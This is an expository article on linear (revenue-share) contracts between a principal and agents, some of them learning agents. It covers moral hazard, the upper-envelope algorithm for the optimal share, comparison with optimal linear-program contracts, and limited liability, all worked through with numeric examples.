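# Linear contracts between a principal and learning agents: why revenue shares are simple to analyse and optimise

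## The principal, the agent and the fixed share

Under a linear contract, one party pays another a fixed fraction of whatever reward the other's work brings in. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) gives music royalties, franchise royalties and sales commissions as examples. Economists study such agreements in contract theory, which deals with paying people whose work the payer cannot watch. The payer is the principal ("she") and the worker is the agent ("he", or "it" when the agent is a program). Much of the theory dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, and two of its founders, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for it. Computer scientists took up the subject later, as online labour platforms and then software agents raised the same problem on a large scale.

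In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers sometimes add a principal who pays the other programs and learns what to pay them, and they often allow her only linear contracts. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives three reasons: linear contracts are easier to analyse and interpret, the best one can be found efficiently with a geometric method, and money can never flow from the agent to the principal. According to *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023), much recent computational work on contracts also deals only or mainly with linear ones. Some researchers instead let the principal set a separate payment for every outcome, as Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues do in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

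### Hidden actions

The case for linear contracts starts from a model in which the principal cannot see what the agent does. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) illustrates it with a salesperson. The company cannot observe how hard he works, but it can count the orders he brings in. Under a flat wage he earns the same whether he works or idles, and since work takes effort, he idles. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

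The same problem arises with software agents. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes an agent that completes tasks with a language model. The agent chooses which model to run and how many tokens (small units of text) to use, but the client sees only the quality of the result. If the client pays by the token, the agent has an incentive to produce more text than the task needs.

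The agent chooses one of n actions. Action i costs him cᵢ and leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ. She observes the outcome but not the action, so her payments can depend only on the outcome. A contract is therefore a list of m payments, t₁ to tₘ, none of which can be negative (a condition called limited liability).

Action i has expected reward Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼrⱼ, the sum of the rewards weighted by their probabilities, and expected payment Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ. The agent's expected payoff is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. These add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action. Because the payment cancels, a contract can change welfare only by changing which action the agent takes.

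The principal announces a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. If he accepts, he takes a hidden action and bears its cost. The outcome follows, the principal collects her reward, and she pays what the contract specifies. She has to commit to the terms before he acts, because if she could rewrite them once the work was done, she would pay nothing, and an agent who foresaw this would do nothing. So she must work out how he will respond to each contract she might offer. This makes the model a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

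Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. A risk-neutral agent values a one-in-ten chance of 10 the same as a certain 1. Few salaried workers feel that way about their income, and an older branch of the economic literature assumes a risk-averse agent instead. In their survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) prefer risk neutrality as the natural starting point for an algorithmic theory. The assumption fits best where an agent does many small jobs, so that good and bad luck even out.

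### What the agent will accept and do

Given a contract, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, his best response. If the principal wants action i, she needs a contract under which

Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every other action k.

This condition is incentive compatibility. The principal also needs the agent to sign the contract. If refusing is worth zero to him, he signs only when Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ 0, a condition called individual rationality.

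Theorists usually fold the second condition into the first by assuming that one of the actions costs nothing. Because payments are never negative, that action always gives the agent at least zero, so its best response does too. The assumption is convenient but fits badly where merely taking part is costly. Tłuczek and colleagues instead give their agents an explicit "reject" move and assign every other move the same fixed cost. Their game also lasts many steps, so individual rationality has to include future gains. An agent accepts a contract if, for some action, today's payment minus today's cost, plus the gains it expects from later steps, is at least zero, so it may accept a loss now.

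When two actions are equally good for the agent but one is much better for the principal, Høgsgaard describes the standard convention as assuming that he picks the one she prefers. The justification is that a tiny increase in the right payment would make him strictly prefer it. An agent who is still learning may not choose this way. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) make little use of the convention in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* because they want results that hold however a learning algorithm breaks ties.

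### An example with three actions

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) use a small example throughout *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. It has three possible rewards, 0, 1 and 7, and three actions, which we can think of as no effort, some effort and a lot of effort. The second to fourth columns give the probability of each reward.

| | reward 0 | reward 1 | reward 7 | expected reward R | cost c | welfare R − c |
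|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The expected reward of action 2 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 7 = 4, and that of action 3 is ⅙ × 1 + ⅚ × 7 = 6. The principal can infer action 1 from a reward of 0, since neither of the other actions can lead to it. After a reward of 1 or 7, the principal cannot be certain which action the agent took. A reward of 1 is three times as likely after action 2 as after action 3, but an agent who takes action 3, which requires the most effort, will still produce it one time in six.

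Suppose a contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three rewards. The expected payment is 0 for action 1, ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 for action 2, and ⅙ × 1 + ⅚ × 3 = 2⅔ for action 3. After costs, the agent's payoffs are 0, 1 and ⅔, so he takes action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2. Action 3 would create more welfare, but it is not incentive compatible under these payments because it would earn the agent only ⅔ more than action 2 and cost him 1 more.

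### One share instead of a list of payments

A linear contract pays the agent tⱼ = αrⱼ for every outcome j, with a single share α between 0 and 1. The contract above is not linear, because the agent gets all of a reward of 1 but only three sevenths of a reward of 7. A basic salary plus commission, which theorists call an affine contract, is not linear either, because it pays the agent even when the reward is zero.

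The expected payment for action i is now Σⱼ qᵢⱼαrⱼ. The share is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum and leaves αRᵢ. The payoffs become:

- agent: αRᵢ − cᵢ
- principal: Rᵢ − αRᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ

The principal bears none of the cost directly, so at whatever share she has promised, she wants the action with the highest expected reward. The agent weighs the full cost against only part of the reward, so he may prefer a different action.

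Suppose she offers α = 0.4. The payments for the three rewards are 0, 0.4 and 2.8, and the averages work out as follows.

| | expected payment 0.4R | cost c | agent's payoff | principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Action 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The agent takes action 2. His payoff of 0.6 is positive, so he is willing to sign. The principal gets 2.4. She would get 3.6 if he chose action 3, but at this share he has no reason to. She could give him a reason by raising α, but she would then keep a smaller share of every reward he produces.

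When α is above zero, the action that maximises αR − c also maximises R − c/α, because dividing every payoff by α does not change their order. The agent therefore acts as if he received the whole reward but paid 1/α times his costs. At a share of 0.4, the costs of 1 and 2 become 2.5 and 5, so he compares 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 with 6 − 5 = 1. This inflation shrinks as α rises and disappears at α = 1, where he chooses the action with the highest welfare and the principal is left with nothing.

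With a general contract, the principal chooses m payments and can raise one without changing the others, but a linear contract lets her choose only α, and each payment is α times the reward. In the example, she cannot pay more for a reward of 7 without also paying proportionally more for a reward of 1, even though the reward of 7 is better evidence of hard work. In return, she needs to know much less, because the probabilities affect both payoffs only through the average reward R. If action 2 produced a certain reward of 4 instead of an even chance of 1 or 7, neither party's payoff would change at any share. To predict the agent's choice, she needs only each action's expected reward and cost, however many outcomes there are.

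Unlike a list of payments, a share also separates how welfare is divided from how much of it there is. For a given action, α determines only the division. At α = 0.4 the agent takes action 2, which produces welfare of 3, and he receives 0.6 while the principal receives 2.4. Any other share that left him at action 2 would divide the same 3. Tłuczek and colleagues prove the counterpart for many agents over many steps, where the sequence of shares can change total welfare only by changing what the agents do.

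### What "learning agent" means

So far the agent has known his costs and odds and has picked his best response at once. Some work on learning keeps that assumption by treating the agent as having already finished learning. Sreenivas and Larson derive the principal's best share for an agent that knows each language model's cost and accuracy at each token budget and responds to any share with the most profitable combination of model and budget. They then have both sides learn through simple trial-and-error algorithms, and both settle close to the predicted behaviour.

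Guruganesh and colleagues study an agent who learns during the contract by adjusting to what each action has paid in the past. His only guarantee is low regret, meaning that over many rounds he does almost as well on average as the best single action would have done. If the principal repeats one contract in every round, he eventually behaves like an agent who best-responds from the start, and the two payoff formulas still apply. If she changes the contract, learning from past payments can lead him to choose an action that no longer suits the current terms.

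The agents of Tłuczek and colleagues learn by reinforcement learning. Training adjusts each agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves from what it observes, to raise its total reward. The principal trains at the same time, but more slowly. She proposes a share α based on the state of the game, so α can change from one step to the next. Within a step, every agent gets the same share, whatever the size of the reward. This qualifies the claim that linear contracts are easy to interpret. A share of 0.4 is easy to understand, but the trained policy that chose it can be hard to analyse, as the researchers acknowledge.

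## Finding the best share by drawing one line per action

For any one action, the agent's payoff αR − c is a straight line when plotted against the share α, where R is the action's expected reward and c is its cost. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues draw one such line per action and use the graph to find the principal's best share. Although she could offer any share between 0 and 1, she needs to compare at most n of them, where n is the number of actions.

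### The agent's lines

The graph has the share α, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the agent's expected payoff on the vertical axis. Action i is the line αRᵢ − cᵢ, whose slope is the expected reward Rᵢ. At α = 0 the line starts at −cᵢ, because the agent receives nothing but still bears the cost. At α = 1 it ends at Rᵢ − cᵢ, the action's welfare.

In the example with three actions, the expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6 and the costs are 0, 1 and 2. The line for action 1 is flat at 0. As the share α goes from 0 to 1, the line for action 2, 4α − 1, rises from −1 to 3, and the line for action 3, 6α − 2, rises from −2 to 4.

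At each share, the agent takes the action whose line is highest. These highest points form the upper envelope. Where two lines meet on the envelope, he takes the action with the steeper line, because he breaks ties in the principal's favour and she prefers the higher reward at any given share. The zero-cost action's line never drops below zero, so he always accepts the contract.

| share α | action 1: 0 | action 2: 4α − 1 | action 3: 6α − 2 | agent takes | principal gets (1 − α)R |
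|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | action 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | action 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | action 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | action 2 | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | action 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | action 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | action 3 | 0 |

The agent changes his action twice, at shares of 1/4 and 1/2. To find these threshold shares without a graph, number the actions on the envelope from left to right, set the payoffs of two neighbours equal, αRᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ₋₁ = αRᵢ − cᵢ, and solve for α:

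αᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).

The numerator is the extra cost of moving up to action i, and the denominator is the extra reward. The agent moves up once his share of each extra unit of reward covers what that unit costs him. For action 2 the threshold is (1 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1/4, and for action 3 it is (2 − 1) / (6 − 4) = 1/2. (A reader who checks the formula against Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, will find the fraction upside down in the text but the right way up in the algorithm.)

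The formula gives a threshold only for actions that are neighbours on the envelope. The lines of actions 1 and 3 also cross, at α = 1/3, but the agent earns 1/3 from action 2 there and nothing from the other two, so the crossing doesn't affect his choice.

### Why reward, cost and welfare rise along the envelope

As the share grows, the agent moves along the envelope from one action to the next. Each move brings a higher expected reward, a higher cost, and welfare at least as high as before. The proof assumes only that the agent takes a best response at every share.

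Let α and β be two shares with α < β. Suppose that he takes action i at α and a different action k at β. Action i is at least as good for him as action k at α, and action k is at least as good as action i at β:

αRᵢ − cᵢ ≥ αRₖ − cₖ

βRₖ − cₖ ≥ βRᵢ − cᵢ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (β − α)(Rₖ − Rᵢ) ≥ 0. Since β is larger than α, Rₖ is at least Rᵢ. If the two rewards were equal, the inequalities would imply equal costs too, and the two actions would have the same line. So if their lines differ, action k has the higher reward.

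Rearranging the inequality at α gives cₖ − cᵢ ≥ α(Rₖ − Rᵢ). When α > 0, the right-hand side is positive, so action k costs more than action i. When α = 0, the inequality gives cₖ ≥ cᵢ, and the costs can't be equal because the agent breaks ties in favour of the higher reward and would already have chosen action k.

Rearranging the inequality at β gives cₖ − cᵢ ≤ β(Rₖ − Rᵢ). Since β is at most 1, the extra cost is no larger than the extra reward, so welfare, R − c, cannot fall.

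Dütting and colleagues prove the same result from the graph. The envelope, which is the highest of the lines at each α, can bend only upwards, so its slope, the expected reward, never falls as α rises. Suppose action i cost less than action k and had higher welfare. Its line would be above action k's at both α = 0 and α = 1, so it would also be above it in between, and action k could never reach the envelope.

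Because the slope only grows as the share rises, each action on the envelope occupies one unbroken interval of shares, from its own threshold up to the next one. Raising the share never reduces the total that the principal and agent divide, but it may reduce the principal's part.

For actions off the envelope, a higher reward does not always mean higher welfare. For example, an action might bring in 0.1 more than its neighbour but cost 0.2 more. The agent would then need a share of at least 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 to choose it over its neighbour, so no share between 0 and 1 is enough.

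### The principal's saw-tooth

Between two thresholds the agent's action stays the same, so raising the share α only gives away more of the same reward, and the principal's payoff (1 − α)Rᵢ falls in a straight line with slope −Rᵢ. If she wants action i, her best share is therefore the threshold αᵢ at the left end of its interval. This means the optimal share is either at a corner of the envelope or zero, the left end of the lowest interval. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) uses the same fact in a model where the agent can combine several actions.

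In the example, the graph of the principal's payoff is a sawtooth. Her payoff is zero for every share below 1/4, because the agent does nothing. At 1/4 it jumps to 3, then falls with slope −4 toward 2 as the share approaches 1/2, where it jumps back to 3. From there it falls with slope −6 to zero at α = 1.

At each threshold the agent is indifferent between his old action and his new one, so he gains nothing by switching, and the principal's payoff jumps by the whole increase in welfare. At a share of 1/4, welfare and her payoff both rise from 0 to 3. At 1/2, welfare rises from 3 to 4, so her payoff rises by 1. This offsets the 1 she lost as the share rose from 1/4 to 1/2, by paying out an extra quarter of an expected reward of 4.

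The best linear contract therefore earns the principal 3, and she can get it with a share of either 1/4 or 1/2. The agent prefers 1/2, which gives him 1 instead of 0. The principal's tie depends on the exact numbers. If action 3 cost 1.9 instead of 2, its threshold would fall to 0.45 and she would earn 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 there, making 0.45 the only best share.

The principal loses far more by setting the share slightly below a threshold than slightly above it. With a share of 0.26 she earns 2.96, but with 0.24 she earns nothing.

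### The procedure and its running time

The algorithm based on this picture takes as input the expected reward and cost of each of n actions, one of which has zero cost.

1. Sort the actions by expected reward. Discard any action for which another one brings at least as much reward at no greater cost (if two actions are identical, keep one). In the remaining list, reward and cost rise together.
2. Go through the list from the lowest reward to the highest and build up the envelope. For each new action, compute its threshold against the action most recently kept. If that threshold is no higher than the one at which the most recent action itself came in, delete the most recent action and compare the new one with the action before it. Repeat until no more deletions follow, then keep the new action.
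3. Delete any action whose threshold is above 1.
4. Compute (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ for each action still on the list, using a threshold of 0 for the lowest one, and choose the largest.

The sort takes the most time, a number of steps proportional to n log n. For a million actions, n log n is about 20 million. Even with the deletions in step 2, the scan takes time proportional to n once the lines are in order, because each line enters the list once and leaves it at most once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the same construction, which it uses to choose message lengths under a budget. If the principal starts from a table of outcome probabilities, she must first compute the expected rewards, which takes about nm multiplications.

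Finding an upper envelope is a standard task in computational geometry. *Halfplane Intersection and Point-Line Duality* (Mount, 2020) explains that it is equivalent to finding the convex hull of a set of points, the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. This gives a second way to draw the principal's problem, with each action as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its expected reward and whose vertical coordinate is its cost. The actions on the envelope are the corners of the hull's lower edge. The slope between two neighbouring corners is the extra cost divided by the extra reward, which is the threshold share. In the example, the points are (0, 0), (4, 1) and (6, 2), and the slopes are 1/4 and 1/2.

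When the agent has too many actions to list, the principal can still find the thresholds if she can work out the agent's best response at any share. The recursive algorithm that Feldman describes starts with the responses at the two ends, α = 0 and α = 1. If they differ, it computes the share at which their lines cross and finds the agent's best response there. If no other action does better at that share, it is the only threshold between the ends. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the search on each side. In the example, the ends give actions 1 and 3, whose lines cross at 1/3. Action 2 does better there, so the algorithm searches both sides and finds 1/4 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

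### An action that no share can induce

Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, which lead with certainty to rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and cost 0, 1 and 2. The actions' lines are α, 3α − 1 and 6α − 2, and the second never reaches the envelope.

The agent never takes the middle action, even though its welfare of 2 is twice that of the easiest one. The middle action earns him more than the easiest only at shares above 1/2, where the hardest action earns him even more. At a share of exactly 1/2, the hardest action earns him 1 and the middle one earns him 1/2. The middle action earns him more than the hardest only at shares below 1/3, where the easiest is better than both. As the share rises, he therefore switches directly from the easiest action to the hardest at 2/5, where both earn him 0.4 and the middle one earns him 0.2.

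Step 2 handles this case correctly. The middle action first joins the list with a threshold of 1/2. The hardest action's threshold against it is 1/3, which is lower, so the procedure deletes the middle action and computes the hardest action's correct threshold, (2 − 0) / (6 − 1) = 2/5. The principal's best share is 2/5, which earns her 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

The middle action is never the agent's best choice. If he took the easiest action three times in five and the hardest twice in five, he would produce the same average reward as the middle action, 3, at an average cost of 0.8 instead of 1. This mixture earns him more than the middle action at every share, so at least one of the two actions in it must too.

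A contract with a separate payment for each outcome can still induce the middle action. If the principal pays 1 for a reward of 3 and nothing otherwise, the agent earns zero from either the easiest or the middle action and loses 2 from the hardest. He breaks the tie in her favour by taking the middle action, which leaves her 2. She would do better to pay 2 for a reward of 6 and nothing otherwise, which induces the hardest action and leaves her 4. But setting each payment separately lets her induce more of the agent's actions than a revenue share does.

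Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that some contract can induce an action unless a mixture of the other actions produces the same probability of every outcome at a lower average cost. A linear contract can't induce an action even if the lower-cost mixture matches only its average reward, and such a mixture is much easier to find.

### One linear program per action

To find the best contract of any kind, the principal solves a separate problem for each action, asking for the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose it. For action i she looks for payments t₁ to tₘ, none of them negative, that minimise the expected payment Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ subject to

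Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k.

This is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under constraints on other weighted sums. It has m unknown payments and n − 1 constraints, plus the requirement that no payment is negative. Solving the program gives the lowest expected payment that induces action i, or shows that no contract can induce that action. The principal solves one program for each of the n actions, subtracts each lowest payment from the action's expected reward, and chooses the action with the largest difference. Economists usually credit this approach to Grossman and Hart, who published it in 1983.

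The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Action 1 needs no payment and earns the principal nothing. For action 2, a payment of 1 for either positive reward covers the agent's cost exactly, and she keeps 4 − 1 = 3. Action 3 is harder because she must make it at least as attractive as action 2. It raises the chance of a reward of 7 from 1/2 to 5/6 and costs the agent 1 more, so the payment for a reward of 7 must exceed the payment for a reward of 1 by at least 3. The cheapest way to do this is to pay 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing for the others. The expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, and she keeps 3.5. Dütting and colleagues confirm in their 2026 introduction that this contract is optimal.

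A linear contract with a share of 1/2 also induces action 3, by paying 0.5 for a reward of 1 and 3.5 for a reward of 7. The gap between the two payments is again 3. But a revenue share must also pay for the smaller reward, so both payments are 0.5 higher than necessary. Action 3 always produces one of these two rewards, so the principal earns exactly 0.5 less.

The optimal contract does not always look so sensible. Dütting and colleagues construct an example with six possible rewards and four actions, costing 0, 1, 2 and 2.2. Each cell below gives the probability of a reward.

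| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Optimal payment (approx.) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The contract induces action 3, with an expected reward of 4.99 and an expected payment of 2.04, which leaves the principal about 2.95. It pays the agent 3.93 for a reward of 5, 2.04 for a reward of 5.1, and nothing for a reward of 5.2. A salesperson on these terms who had sold 5.2 worth of goods could earn more by cancelling or hiding an order.

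The payments make sense if each reward is treated as evidence of the agent's action. A reward of 5.2 is possible only under action 4, which has an expected reward 0.1 higher than action 3 but costs 0.2 more. The principal does not want the agent to choose action 4, so she pays nothing for a reward of 5.2. If she required that a higher reward never earn a lower payment, an expected payment of 2.04 would no longer be enough to induce action 3.

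A revenue share never rewards the agent for hiding an order, because his payment always rises with the reward. In this example, though, the principal would give up a lot for that protection. Actions 1, 2 and 3 have expected rewards of 2.01, 3.50 and 4.99, and their lines all meet at a share of about 0.67. At that share the agent moves directly from action 1 to action 3, and the principal keeps only about 1.63. She does better with a share of zero, which leaves him at action 1 and earns her about 2.01.

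The two kinds of contract differ little in computing time when the outcomes are few enough to list. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, note that the n linear programs take time polynomial in n and m, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of them. But the standard methods take more steps when the input numbers have more digits. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm for the optimal contract avoids this dependence on digits, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a review from November 2026, still lists the question. The envelope procedure for linear contracts does avoid it, because it uses only sorting and a few arithmetic operations per action.

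### Only the averages matter

The larger difference is in what the principal has to know. Under a linear contract, both payoffs depend only on each action's expected reward and cost. Two settings with the same expected rewards and costs therefore have the same lines, saw-tooth and best share, even if their outcomes and probabilities differ.

Most later results on linear contracts build on this one. It does not hold for unrestricted contracts, as three versions of the running example show. In all three, the actions have expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6 and costs of 0, 1 and 2, and action 1 always yields a reward of 0.

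| What actions 2 and 3 produce | Best linear contract earns | Best unrestricted contract earns |
|---|---|---|
| a reward of 7 with probability 4/7 (action 2) or 6/7 (action 3), and otherwise 0 | 3 | 3 |
| the original mixture of rewards of 1 and 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| a certain reward of 4 (action 2) or 6 (action 3) | 3 | 4 |

If the only possible rewards are 0 and 7, the principal has a single payment to set. To induce action 3 she must pay 3.5 for a reward of 7, which is a share of one half, so a linear contract is optimal. If each action's reward is certain, she can infer the action from the reward, so she can pay the agent's cost of 2 for a reward of 6 and keep the entire welfare of 4. The original example lies between these two cases, since a reward of 1 is some evidence that the agent took action 2 but not proof.

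Under an unrestricted contract, the principal earns each reward and also uses it as evidence about what the agent did. Dütting and colleagues observe that the strength of this evidence is highly sensitive to the exact probabilities, so the optimal payments are too. A linear contract does not use this evidence, so it earns her less in two of the three versions, but she can set it without knowing the probabilities.

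The difference is greatest when there are too many outcomes to list. If an agent sells 30 products, each of which a customer may or may not buy, there are 2³⁰ possible sets of sales, more than a billion, and an unrestricted contract may set a different payment for each. Dütting and colleagues study settings like this, where each product sells independently with a probability that depends on the agent's action. They prove that computing the optimal contract is NP-hard even for a fixed number of actions, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. For a linear contract, the principal can compute an action's expected reward by multiplying each product's profit by its chance of selling under that action and adding up the 30 terms, and then apply the envelope procedure as before.

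The result depends on the agent being risk neutral. A risk-averse agent would prefer a share of a certain reward of 4 to the same share of a reward equally likely to be 1 or 7, so his payoff would no longer be a line in α with slope R. To draw the envelope, the principal still needs to know the cost and average reward of each action on it, including actions the agent would take only at shares she has never offered.

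## Payments that never run from agent to principal

Tłuczek and colleagues list limited liability as one advantage of linear contracts. It requires the payment to the agent to satisfy tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j, however unlikely. A contract that pays the agent 10 on average but charges him 1 in one rare outcome violates this condition.

A linear contract pays the agent tⱼ = αrⱼ, which cannot be negative when the share α and the reward rⱼ are both at least zero. Both conditions are needed, and either can fail.

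A principal has no reason to choose a negative share, since it would fine the agent for producing anything. But a program that sets the share can still produce one. In Tłuczek and colleagues' model, the principal draws each share from a normal distribution whose mean and spread she learns, and a normal distribution gives some probability to negative numbers. Payments are therefore guaranteed never to run from agent to principal only if the program clips every draw to the range from 0 to 1.

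### When the lowest reward is not zero

The condition on rewards fails whenever the agent can lose the principal's money. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) describes a college endowment that hires a fund manager and pays him 10% of the amount by which he beats an index fund. If he manages 100 million and ends the year 2 million behind the index, a linear contract requires him to pay the endowment 200,000.

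If the endowment pays him nothing in bad years, it rewards gambling. Suppose he stakes 10 million on a fair coin toss. The endowment gains nothing on average, but he receives 1 million if he wins and owes nothing if he loses, so he gains an average of 500,000.

She could also measure the reward from its lowest possible value, x₁, and pay α(x − x₁), where x is the reward she receives. This payment is never negative, but it can be very expensive. A fund can lose everything, so the manager would receive 10% of the fund's value at the end of the year, or about 10 million for a year in which he did no better than leaving the money where it was.

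The same formula helps the principal when the lowest reward is above zero. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the agent can produce a reward of 1 at no cost or a reward of 3 at a cost of 4/3. An ordinary revenue share must be at least 2/3 to induce the second action. The principal then pays 2 for a reward of 3 and keeps 1, which is no more than she would get by offering him nothing. If she instead pays two thirds of the excess over 1, the agent gets 4/3 for a reward of 3 and nothing for a reward of 1. He still takes the second action, and she keeps 5/3, the most that any contract without negative payments can earn her. The ordinary share earns her less because it also pays him for the first unit of reward, which she would receive whatever he did.

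### Selling the project

If the principal could charge the agent, she would not need a carefully designed contract. Dütting and colleagues point out that she could sell him the project for just under the highest welfare that any action produces. He would then keep the whole reward, so he would choose the action with the highest welfare, and she would collect nearly all of that welfare as the price.

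In the running example, action 3 gives the highest welfare, 4. It produces a reward of 7 with probability 5/6 and a reward of 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent buys the project for 4. Action 3 brings him 6 on average and costs him 2, so he breaks even, while the other actions would lose him money. The principal gets 4, compared with 3.5 from the best contract without negative payments and 3 from the best revenue share, both calculated in the previous section.

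The sale transfers all the risk to the agent. When the reward is 7, he gains 1 after paying the price of 4 and the cost of 2. When it is 1, he loses 5. A risk-neutral agent with enough money would accept this, but many agents would refuse or lack the money. Dütting and colleagues justify limited liability in *The Complexity of Contracts* by noting that the principal typically has "deeper pockets" than the agent, and so can better bear expenses and risks. They compare limited liability to the older assumption that the agent is risk averse, which also rules out the sale.

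Selling also requires the principal to know what the project is worth. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2011) studies an investment manager who knows more about future returns than the principal who hires him. Any positive price would be too high for him in some circumstances, so a fixed price guarantees her nothing. Sharing the excess return with him guarantees her a minimum part of the achievable surplus, as long as costs are not too high relative to returns.

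### The price of the constraint

At a share of 1/2, the agent takes action 3 and keeps 1 on average after his costs. Limited liability lets him keep this 1 by preventing the principal from charging him an entry fee of 1 before he starts. He would owe the fee whichever action he took, so it would not affect his choice, and he would still be willing to sign.

No contract without negative payments lets the principal recover all of it. Even the best one, which pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise, leaves the agent 0.5 ahead, because the principal cannot charge the agent when the reward is 1.

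At the principal's other best share, 1/4, the agent's net payoff is zero, but he takes action 2, which produces welfare of 3 instead of the possible 4.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model where the agent runs a dynamical system and the principal pays one of two amounts depending on a statistical test. Without limited liability, the best contract makes the agent indifferent both between signing and refusing and between the intended behaviour and the alternative. With limited liability, only the second indifference has to hold, so the agent may be better off signing than refusing.

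Limited liability, the rule that payments never run from agent to principal, does not always reduce the principal's profit. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) considers several agents who each succeed or fail at their own task. If agent i bears a cost cᵢ and succeeds with probability qᵢ, the principal can pay him cᵢ/qᵢ for a success and nothing for a failure. His expected payment is then cᵢ, and she keeps all the welfare without charging anyone. This works because an agent who does not work gains nothing from the payment. Limited liability does matter when the principal must use simpler rules, such as paying every successful agent an amount that depends only on how many succeeded.

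### Salaries, commissions and fees

The table compares the common forms of pay using the running example. Its second column lists the payments for rewards of 0, 1 and 7, and a negative number is a payment from the agent to the principal.

| Contract | Payments | Agent takes | Agent's average payoff | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary of 1 | 1, 1, 1 | action 1 | 1 | −1 |
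| Salary of 0.5 plus half the reward | 0.5, 1, 4 | action 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Half the reward | 0, 0.5, 3.5 | action 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Best contract without negative payments | 0, 0, 3 | action 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Entry fee of 1, then half the reward | −1, −0.5, 2.5 | action 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sale for 4 | −4, −3, 3 | action 3 | 0 | 4 |

A salary on top of a commission never helps the principal in this model. The agent receives it whatever he does, so it changes only how much she pays. Dütting and colleagues use this observation to show that she can always drop the salary and keep the commission. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent who produces several kinds of output and can always scale back his work. Among contracts that combine a non-negative salary with a rate for each kind of output, the cheapest one that induces a given action has no salary.

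An entry fee is a negative salary, so the principal would like one for the same reason. Franchise agreements often combine a fee with a royalty, and in the table this combination earns her as much as an outright sale while exposing the agent to less risk. If action 3 produces a reward of 1, the agent loses 2.5 under the fee and 5 under the sale. Giving the agent a smaller share lowers the fee, but he would no longer choose action 3 if his share fell below 1/2.

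### What limited liability does not guarantee

Individual rationality, the condition under which the agent signs, concerns his average payoff. The sale for 4 satisfies it, since he breaks even on average, but violates limited liability. A share of zero satisfies limited liability, since it never charges the agent anything, but he would refuse it if taking part were costly. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) lists the two as separate constraints in a model where the parties interact over many steps. Its agent can quit at any step, after which he receives no payment and bears no further cost. This ensures that continuing is never worse than quitting, but it does not refund earlier costs.

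Limited liability also puts no upper limit on what the principal pays. A flat salary of 1 satisfies it but gives her a loss whenever the reward is zero. A linear contract never makes her pay more than she receives, but only because α is at most 1. Capping α at 1 does not reduce the profit she can make, since a share above 1 would give her a loss on every positive reward. Chassang explicitly requires each payment to be at least zero and at most the wealth available at the end of that period.

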